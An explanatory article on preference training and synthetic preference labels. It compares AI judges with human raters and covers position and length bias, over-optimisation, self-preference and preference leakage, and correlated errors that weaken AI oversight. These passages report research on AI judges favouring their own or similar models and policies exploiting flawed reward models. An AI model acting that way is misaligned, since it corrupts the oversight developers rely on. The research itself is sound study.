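# Training AI systems on synthetic preference data and correcting them with limited human feedback

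## Preference training and where synthetic data enters it

Preference training is a late stage of language model development in which developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer that judges prefer. By then, pre-training has taught the model to predict the next piece of text, and fine-tuning on written examples has taught it to answer questions. Neither stage provides a measure of quality, so developers take two or more of the model's answers to the same prompt, ask a judge which is best, and train the model on these judgments. The method suits goals like tact or clarity, for which nobody can write down a formula. Picking the better of two condolence letters, for example, is far easier than writing a good one. When the judges are people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

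OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for preference training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the ranking data covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

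People are slow and expensive judges, while a language model can judge a pair of responses in seconds. Many developers now train on synthetic preference data, in which a model, a rule or a simulated person labels the better response in each pair. If the aim is to please people, these labels are useful only to the extent that they match the ones people would have given. A few human labels may be enough to correct the mismatches. The number needed, and which mismatches they can correct, depend on how training uses a label.

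### From a preference pair to a score

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a real pair of answers to a question about who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person comparing them chose the second.

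A label of this kind gives an order and no sizes. To get sizes, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

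Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Adding 100 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter. The model also assumes a single reward scale for everyone. If 60 people in 100 choose the first answer, the fitted difference is 0.41, whether all 100 were unsure or 60 firmly preferred the first answer and 40 firmly preferred the second.

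A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer a score. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. With $y_w$ for the winning answer in each pair and $y_l$ for the losing one, that means minimising

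$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. Nothing in the formula records who supplied the verdict.

### From a score to a trained model

In the reinforcement-learning version of preference training, a model called the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. If training goes far enough, the score rises while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. This happens because the reward model has learned from a limited set of pairs and gives some texts high scores for bad reasons, and training makes the policy more likely to produce those texts. Liu and colleagues list the usual symptoms as repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that people judge to be poor.

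The standard defence is a penalty for drifting. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

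This problem has an exact solution, and its form matters for everything that follows about bad labels:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy's probability for each answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is small, slight differences in reward greatly change the policy's behaviour.

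Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same solution to dispense with the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can afford to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, the DPO loss:

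$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. It does not require sampling from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as reinforcement learning.

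The gradient of this loss gives a pair more weight the more strongly the policy favours the answer labelled as worse. When the labels are correct, this focuses training on the pairs the policy ranks wrongly. But an incorrect synthetic label has the most influence when the policy already ranks the two answers correctly. The reward-model loss weights its pairs in the same way.

### Three kinds of synthetic preference data

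The most common kind of synthetic preference data keeps the same answers but replaces the human label with an AI label, supplied by an AI judge, a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of AI and human labels in training, uses a typical procedure. The prompt contains an explanation of what makes a good summary, a text with two summaries of it, and a request to answer "1" or "2". The label is the relative probability that the judge gives to those two tokens, so a close call can count as 0.55 instead of 1. Since AI judges often favour whichever answer comes first, the procedure runs each comparison twice, once in each order. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in preference training is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method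 of having a model judge answers against written principles.

Other pairs need no judge, because whoever builds them knows the better answer in advance. In mathematics, a correct solution can serve as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter of the textbook, gives another example. A developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks for a goldfish poem without that condition. The developer pairs both poems with the first prompt and labels the one that meets the condition as the winner. Such a label is nearly always right about the property used to build the pair, but it carries no information about anything else. If the winning poem is also duller, training rewards the dullness too.

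The remaining kind of synthetic preference data comes from simulated people. A developer instructs a language model to answer or choose as a particular person would, perhaps giving an age, a country, some stated opinions and a few past choices. This is appealing because preferences differ from person to person, while a single AI judge gives one verdict for everybody. PRISM, the dataset behind the South African example, contains conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries along with facts about each of them, and Liu and colleagues study the variation among those people in its own right. A simulation can fail in more ways than an ordinary AI judge. It can get the average right but individuals wrong, or exaggerate the differences between groups, and checking average agreement would not detect either error.

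### What labels cost

Synthetic preference labels are used mainly because they are cheaper than human ones, though published prices vary a good deal. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one. The AI figure covers two passes through GPT-4 at 2023 rates, each with 830 tokens of prompt and 61 tokens of written reasoning. The human figure applies Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words to a typical 304 words of reading. Neither figure includes the cost of training the annotators or setting up the model.

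The gap has widened since. Lambert's 2026 edition puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, and that of an AI label at under a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of what a fixed budget buys, estimates that commissioning a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 to $1.55 in labour, while a synthetic pair costs 1.0 to 1.9 cents, including the cost of generating the conversation. By these estimates, one human pair costs as much as 65 to 150 synthetic pairs.

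The cost gap is not always so large. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports only 10 to 70 cents per human-annotated pair, with each pair taking between ten seconds and five minutes. Time was scarcer than money in that project, where fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. An expensive AI judge can also eliminate the saving. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which studies a labelling task that doesn't involve preferences, GPT-5.2 Pro cost an estimated $0.36 per example, while crowdworkers cost £0.41 for an example labelled by three of them. A self-hosted model cost at most a quarter of a cent. The hundredfold saving applies to small or cheap judges, and these figures don't show whether such judges are good enough.

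Unit prices also don't reflect how teams buy human data. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and early batches that the buyer partly discards. Preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a new model needs new pairs. A team can rerun an AI judge on them overnight, but it can't get new human labels that quickly through a vendor contract.

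### Noise and bias

Suppose 100 people compare a short correct answer with a long padded one, and 60 prefer the short one. A careless labeller records their choices but flips 20 per cent of them at random. The short answer keeps 48 of its 60 votes and gains 8 of the 40 cast for the long one, so it still leads, 56 to 44.

A lead of that size could easily be luck in a sample of 100 such labels, but is unlikely to be in a sample of 1,000. Label errors that fall at random and average out as data grow are called noise. Because of noise, it takes nearly three times as many labels from the careless labeller as from a careful one to establish the order with the same confidence. The measured gap between the answers also stays too small however large the sample, though someone who knows the flip rate can correct for this.

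Bias is label error that consistently leans in one direction, so it does not average out. For example, if a labeller always picks the longer answer, a shorter but better answer loses all 100 of 100 comparisons, and collecting a million more labels makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The formula for the best policy shows how each labeller affects a trained model. Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equally often, we ignore all other answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

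| Source of the labels | Labels favouring the short answer | Reward gap, short minus long | Short answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| Their verdicts with 20% flipped at random | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| A labeller that always picks the longer answer | 0% | falls without limit | close to 0% |

Training turns a 60–40 preference into near-uniform behaviour, even when the preference is for the worse response. A judge that slightly but consistently favours padding can therefore lead to a policy that pads almost every time.

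The disagreement rate, the share of pairs on which the AI and human labels differ, doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Two judges could each contradict people on 100 of 1,000 pairs, one making its errors at random and the other only on pairs where the longer answer is worse. Their disagreement rates would be the same, but only the second judge would teach the policy to pad its answers.

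Lambert offers a rule of thumb, without measurements, that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". It is easy to believe that human data is noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons, though some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste. The claim that human data has low bias is harder to accept. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports that human evaluators preferred the summaries of a policy trained on human labels to those of its starting model 73 per cent of the time, but only 61 per cent after a statistical adjustment for length. The adjustment is rough, and a longer summary may be better because it covers more. But people may also reward length for its own sake, in which case AI labels that faithfully copied their verdicts would too. An AI label's bias is its systematic departure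 from the verdicts of the people whose preferences the developer wants to follow. Collecting more labels from those people cannot show whether they are good judges.

### Many synthetic labels and a few human ones

The general method starts with an AI judge labelling a large set of pairs, say 100,000. People then label a small random sample of the same pairs, called the double-labelled sample because each pair in it has both a human and an AI label. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 70 per cent of all pairs. In a double-labelled sample of 1,000 pairs, it also picks the longer answer 70 per cent of the time, while people pick it 55 per cent of the time. The judge's rate is about 15 percentage points higher than people's, and subtracting that difference from its overall rate gives a corrected estimate of 55 per cent.

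The pairs that people label must be drawn at random, or the correction must account for how they were chosen. If people label only easy pairs, they measure the judge's bias only on those pairs. Knowing the judge's average bias is also not enough for training, since a judge may favour length in essays but not in code. Some methods therefore build the correction into the training loss, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Xia and others that this approach can recover human preferences under stated conditions.

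In many experiments, the "human" labels come from a stronger model standing in for people, so the source of the labels needs checking each time. Success in such an experiment means that a few labels from one model corrected many labels from another. The test can't reveal errors that all language models share, which are the ones a developer has most reason to fear.

The last step is for people who had no part in producing the training data to judge the finished policy's answers. Accuracy on stored labels is a poor substitute for this test. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* trained two summarising policies on AI labels, one set from a one-line prompt and the other from a detailed prompt that also asked for written reasoning. The reward model from the one-line prompt matched held-out human preferences more often, at 77.9 per cent against 74.2, but people preferred the summaries from the detailed prompt's policy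 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after adjusting for length.

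## Comparisons of AI and human judgements of the same answers

The most direct way to check an AI judge is to measure how often it agrees with people about which answer is better, using the same pairs of answers. This requires no model training, so researchers have done it many times, often with the latest judges. The percentages are easy to misread, though, because people also disagree with one another.

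### How often people agree

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that Ouyang and colleagues screened InstructGPT's contractors, partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels, before the contractors reached their 73 per cent agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers also agreed with each other on 73 per cent of pairs of summaries, and paid labellers agreed with them on 77 per cent. Agreement in that project ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent.

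An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer in a pair. Two people picked at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. If 70 per cent of people prefer the first answer, those rates are 58 and 70 per cent.

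The rate at which people agree with each other still limits how well an AI judge can score. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, so a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen contractor between 73 and 84 per cent of the time. The figure would be 84 per cent if every pair of answers split people 84 to 16, and 73 per cent if people were unanimous on 46 per cent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A judge that scored 73 per cent could therefore have reached the highest possible score or fallen 11 points short of it.

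In the best-known comparison, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 and 58 experts, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models to 80 questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with an expert on 85 per cent of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 81 per cent. Because the experts disagreed among themselves, the best possible score was roughly 81 to 89 per cent. GPT-4's score rose from 70 per cent when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100 per cent when one was far stronger, so including more easy pairs raises a study's agreement rate.

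### Agreement by kind of task

AI judges do best when they have something definite to check. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether an answer broke a particular rule. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Gemma 4 judged which of two dialogue systems a user would find more satisfying. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), the task was to choose the more persuasive of two arguments. *HREF* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 11 categories of instruction.

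| Study | Question | AI judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Does the answer break the rule? | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Which chatbot answer is better? | 85% | 81% |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Which system would satisfy the user more? | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Which argument is more persuasive? | 72.0% | 56.0% |
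| *HREF* | Which answer responds better to the instruction? | 64.8% | 67.0% |

The persuasiveness row makes the judge look better than it should, because the 72 per cent is its agreement with the majority of several people, while the 56 per cent is agreement between individuals. A majority vote removes much of the individual variation and so is easier to agree with, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns about its own figures. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also reports a fairer test, which removed one person at a time and measured how well that person and the judge each agreed with the remaining people. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84 per cent of these comparisons.

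The dialogue figures leave out ties, which people and judges treat differently. People called 22 per cent of pairs about the same, compared with 7.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 0.6 per cent for Gemma 4. With ties included, agreement fell to 59 per cent between judges and people and to 47 per cent among people. A developer using these judges would train on many confident labels for pairs that people consider equal.

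Other 2026 results fit the same pattern. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognise when not to act, GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 97.1 per cent of 277 responses. The AI judge in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared pairs of caregiving dialogue responses and matched the majority of three people 81.3 per cent of the time. The judge in *SABER-Math* (2026) compared the relevance of mathematical search results. It matched people on 78 per cent of 200 pairs, and on 86 per cent of the pairs whose two results were far apart in the final ranking. But these studies also used different judges, people and examples, so the kind of task may not be the only reason their rates differ.

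In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five AI judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and three people scored the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. When they scored whether an answer met the checkable requirements of the task, the correlation between a judge's scores and a person's was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between two people. When they scored whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.21 between a judge and a person, and 0.36 between two people. Since the judges, people and answers were the same in both cases, the difference between the two results must come from what they were asked to assess.

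The study also shows how much the result depends on what the judges are compared with. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared them with the average of the three people instead of with one person at a time, the figure rose from 0.42 to 0.52, which would have put the judges ahead of people instead of behind them.

### Judges with the same rate and different errors

Since an agreement rate doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones, it can hide a judge that fails on one kind of prompt. Here are two imaginary judges that each match people on 800 of 1,000 pairs:

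| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Judge A matches people | Judge B matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 800 | 640 (80%) | 800 (100%) |
| Requests for emotional support | 200 | 160 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

Judge A errs at random, but training on Judge B's labels would teach a model to give distressed people the answers they like less. A small double-labelled sample can distinguish the two judges if someone groups the results by type of prompt. Fifty random pairs would include about ten requests for support. Judge B would get all ten wrong, but Judge A would have only about a one in ten million chance of doing so.

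Real judges also differ in how one-sided their errors are. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared several judges with legal experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored nearly the same, at 0.726 and 0.715. But Gemini wrongly failed more than three times as many answers as it wrongly passed, whereas GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 despite its lower kappa because an answer had to pass every item on a list, so one-sided errors would have accumulated across items. In the drug discovery study, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the human majority on the completeness of 7 out of 30 answers, and was stricter each time. If its errors had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going the same way would have been 1 in 64.

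*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI preferences for where an advertisement appears in a chatbot's answer. It took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement at the front of the answer, early in it, late in it or at the end. People and AI judges compared these versions with the advertisement marked as sponsored and with it unmarked. People liked the late position best when the advertisement was unmarked and the end position best when it was marked. All eight frontier models used as judges favoured the end for marked advertisements, and seven also favoured it for unmarked ones. Their preference was often far stronger than people's. On a scale where the four positions' scores add up to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end position 0.85 for marked advertisements, while people gave it 0.36.

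No judge matched people on much more than half of these comparisons, which had three possible verdicts, including a tie. Ai and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on some of the human choices, and it predicted the rest better than any of the frontier judges. The improvement was modest for marked advertisements, from 48.1 per cent for the best frontier judge to 50.5, and larger for unmarked ones, from 50.3 to 55.8. The frontier judges had therefore missed some regularity in people's choices, so randomness in those choices does not fully explain the low agreement.

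### Position and length

Running each comparison in both orders also tests for position bias, since a judge unaffected by order will pick the same answer both times. Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023 on pairs of similar answers from a single model. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65 per cent of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46 per cent and Claude-v1 on 24 per cent. All three mostly favoured the answer shown first.

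Newer judges still have the problem. In the advertising study, the eight judges failed the swap test on 31 per cent of comparisons on average, and the best of them on 24 per cent. Both studies used pairs that were nearly alike, so failure rates on ordinary pairs are probably lower. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the most common remedy is to accept a verdict only if it stays the same after the swap, and otherwise to record a tie. This removes the bias towards one position, but it can't recover a preference that the judge didn't express consistently.

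Length bias is harder to isolate because longer answers are often better. To control for this, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 per cent of the time. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) ran a similar test on judges that handle images as well as text, using longer rewrites with the same meaning, and found that these judges were biased more by length than by position.

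Such tests need no human labels because the extra text is designed to be worthless. For ordinary answers, comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on pairs of about equal length helps show whether the judge rewards length more than people do. If they agree on those pairs but disagree when one answer is much longer, length is the likely cause. Any disagreement on the equal-length pairs has another cause. The advertising pairs are close to an equal-length test, since both versions contain the same answer and nearly the same advertisement, and the judges still disagreed with people.

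### Preference for a model's own text and its relatives'

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own text more highly than people or other judges do. A high score for its own answers doesn't prove self-preference, because the answers may be good. In the 2023 experts' study, GPT-4's answers won 10 per cent more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's won 25 per cent more often when Claude-v1 was the judge. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues thought the differences too small and the data too limited to determine whether the models showed self-preference.

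Evidence is mixed on whether current models favour their own answers or those of related models. In *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.5 scored 52.6 per cent with its relative GPT-5.4 as the judge, 51.2 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.2 per cent with GLM-5, which shows no sign of favouritism. *Legal Research Bench* also found no leniency by judges towards models from their own family. But *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to score their own outputs higher, and *RankJudge* (2026) warns of a strong self-preference in GPT-5.5, which had also generated and verified that benchmark's data. The results may differ because the legal and abstention judges had definite criteria to apply, which left less room for style to influence their judgements.

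A less obvious version arises when one model writes training data and then judges the model trained on it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the students' answers to two standard sets of questions.

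The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it gets from both teachers. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60 per cent and Gemini gives that student 40 per cent, GPT-4o's rate is 20 per cent above the average of 50. The score is the average of this figure and the equivalent figure for Gemini's student. For students built on Mistral-7B, it was 23.6 per cent between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent between Llama and Gemini, and about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. Results were similar for students built on Qwen-2.5-14B.

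The score can't show which judge departs from people. Without ties, each win for one student is a loss for the other, so both halves of the calculation measure the same gap between two judges. Every large score also involved Gemini. Li and colleagues provide better evidence from human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 erred in the student's favour more often than against it, by 17.8 percentage points. Telling GPT-4 about the problem in the prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

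The score depended heavily on how the student was trained. It was 23.6 per cent when the student was fine-tuned on the teacher's own answers, but 5.2 per cent with DPO, where the teacher only labelled pairs of existing answers. The DPO setup is closer to how synthetic preference data is usually used, so the 23.6 per cent figure overstates the risk there. The score was also lower when the judge was less closely related to the teacher: 8.9 per cent with another model from the teacher's series, and 2.8 per cent with a model from an older series by the same company.

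When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. But Li and colleagues trained a small classifier that could tell which of three students had written an answer 82 per cent of the time, so the teachers had left detectable differences in their students' writing. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score between the GPT and Gemini judges, from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

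### Whether AI judges can check one another

One response to these biases is to take a majority vote among several judges. If three judges are each wrong on 20 per cent of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10 per cent. With nine such judges, it is wrong on 2 per cent. If the judges all make the same errors, the majority is still wrong on 20 per cent, however many judges vote.

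Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models share their mistakes. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

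Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected from independent models with the same accuracy. A value of zero means the models agree no more often than expected by chance.

They then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Some of the difference was deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the link remained after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent. A judge from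 a different company may therefore still favour models that resemble it.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate bands, which is the finding that bears most on voting. The study covers models available by early 2025 and questions with right answers, so its numbers may not apply to today's judges or to preferences.

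Mukherjee and colleagues tested preferences on 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions in three Indian languages. The AI judges agreed with one another more (kappa 0.445) than with people (kappa 0.128). Adding judges to an ensemble moved its scores closer to what the judges had in common, not to what people valued. High agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence of quality. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, pairs of AI judges agreed on 82 to 91 per cent of untied comparisons, but judges that shared a bias could agree just as often.

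Agreement between two judges is a reasonable guide to which labels need checking. In the dialogue study, the two judges agreed on 74 per cent of pairs. On the untied pairs among these, they matched people 83 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent overall. Combining judges' votes was less useful. In *AgentAbstain*, a vote of three judges matched people on 94.6 per cent of responses, while GPT-5.4 alone matched them on 97.1 per cent. In the advertising study, even a vote of all eight judges did worse than the small model trained on human choices.

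### Errors by human raters

When an AI judge and a person disagree, the person may be wrong. Zheng and colleagues showed experts GPT-4's verdict whenever it differed from the expert's own. The experts called it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 per cent. Some may have been swayed without having made a mistake, but that is unlikely to explain every case.

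People share some of the AI judges' biases. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalysed the same data and found that both the experts and GPT-4 chose longer answers more often. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people and GPT-4 Turbo had a similar position bias, though people's was larger in the baseline without a debate. Paid raters may also reward something other than what the developer wants. The 2023 survey describes an early project by Ziegler and others in which researchers agreed with each other on about 60 per cent of four-way choices, but with their labellers on only 38 or 46 per cent, depending on the task.

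Human labels are an imperfect standard, but their errors are partly noise, which more labels can reduce. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common verdict of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. People can also be highly consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. When people agree this closely, disagreement among them can hardly explain why an AI judge's ratings differ from theirs. Finding a bias that all the raters share requires a separate standard, such as an answer known to be correct or one known to be padded.

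### Answers outside the sample

All these studies use a fixed set of answers, which existing models wrote before anyone trained on the labels. Suppose only 1 pair in 100 contains a badly padded answer, and the judge always prefers the padding. This lowers its agreement with people by only one percentage point, which is hard to detect in a small sample. Yet training on those labels can make padding common. Once most of the policy's answers are badly padded, the judge is wrong about most of them, and the original agreement rate does not measure this.

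In *Preference Leakage*, the student models' answers carried traces of their teacher models only because of training. Comparing AI and human judgements of answers written before that training therefore could not have measured how the teachers would judge the students' answers.

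## Comparisons of simulated people with real answers and behaviour

Agreement rates show whether a model grades text as people do. Developers also use models in place of people to write text that readers would like or to answer questions as a particular person would. Testing these uses requires records of what people did or said, such as votes on a website or answers to an opinion poll.

### What models write when asked to be popular

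For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, where users vote on each other's answers. Vote counts depend on how many people saw a question, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. For 900 questions, they kept one real answer at each level and asked four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 70B) to write an answer aimed at each level. The human label is an answer's rank by votes, and the synthetic label is the level the model was asked to target.

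DeepSeek-V3.2 scored every answer on ten qualities in three groups. Logic covers claims, evidence and depth of reasoning, affect covers emotion and appeals to shared values, and expression covers readable, striking or quotable wording. On a sample of 100 questions, the group scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 with the consensus of two human annotators.

The table gives the correlation between each group of scores and the engagement level, for 565 subjective questions with DeepSeek as the writer.

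| Answers | Logic | Affect | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, ranked by votes | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek's, by target level | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

When DeepSeek wrote answers meant to be more popular, it increased every feature, especially explicit reasoning. But real answers with more explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes. The pattern was much the same for objective questions.

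### The transfer test

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small statistical model, the predictor, to guess an answer's engagement level from its ten scores. They trained it on one kind of answer and tested it on the other. These are the averages over the four models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with engagement level | Finds the top answer of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers | Synthetic answers | 0.947 | 90% |
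| Real answers | Synthetic answers | 0.759 | 80% |
| Synthetic answers | Real answers | −0.073 | 25% |

The predictor trained on synthetic answers ranks other synthetic answers almost perfectly but does no better than guessing on real ones, whereas the predictor trained on real answers works well on synthetic ones. The correlations above suggest why. Expression is the best indicator of votes on real answers and also rises with the target level in synthetic ones, so a rule based on expression works for both. A rule based mainly on logic works only for synthetic answers. An analysis of the predictors fits this explanation. Logic accounted for 51 to 55 per cent of the influence on predictions after training on synthetic answers, and 22 to 24 per cent after training on real ones.

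A developer who checks a reward model only against held-out synthetic pairs has only the kind of evidence in the table's top row. The test must run in the same direction as preference training, from synthetic labels to human outcomes, to detect a gap. Running it only in the other direction would have given 0.759 and hidden the gap.

The fall from 0.947 to −0.073 overstates the loss, though, because votes are hard to predict from text. A predictor using the same ten scores, presumably trained on real votes, reached only 0.359 on real answers, so 0.359 is a fairer target than 0.947 for a predictor trained on synthetic data.

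There are also two possible reasons for the failure. The models may associate popularity with the wrong qualities, or synthetic answers may look so unlike real ones that any rule learned from them fails on real answers. Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't fully exclude the second. Three other types of predictor did little better, with correlations from −0.080 to 0.094, but the same mismatch would have affected them. A separate test provides better evidence because four AI judges ranked the real answers directly. Their rankings had correlations of between −0.13 and 0.18 with the votes, so the models do poorly even on real text. A double-labelled sample avoids the ambiguity, since the human and AI labels apply to the same answers.

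### Removing the extra explanation

The same researchers tried to close the gap by editing the synthetic answers. Their method, Ontology-Masked Reasoning Autoencoding (OMRA), finds passages that spell out the reasoning more than necessary, such as numbered steps and sentences that tie a claim to its evidence. It blanks out these passages and has a model write replacements. The new text must keep the answer's position and facts, and may add emotion or striking wording only where the draft supports it. A final pass checks for remaining over-explanation.

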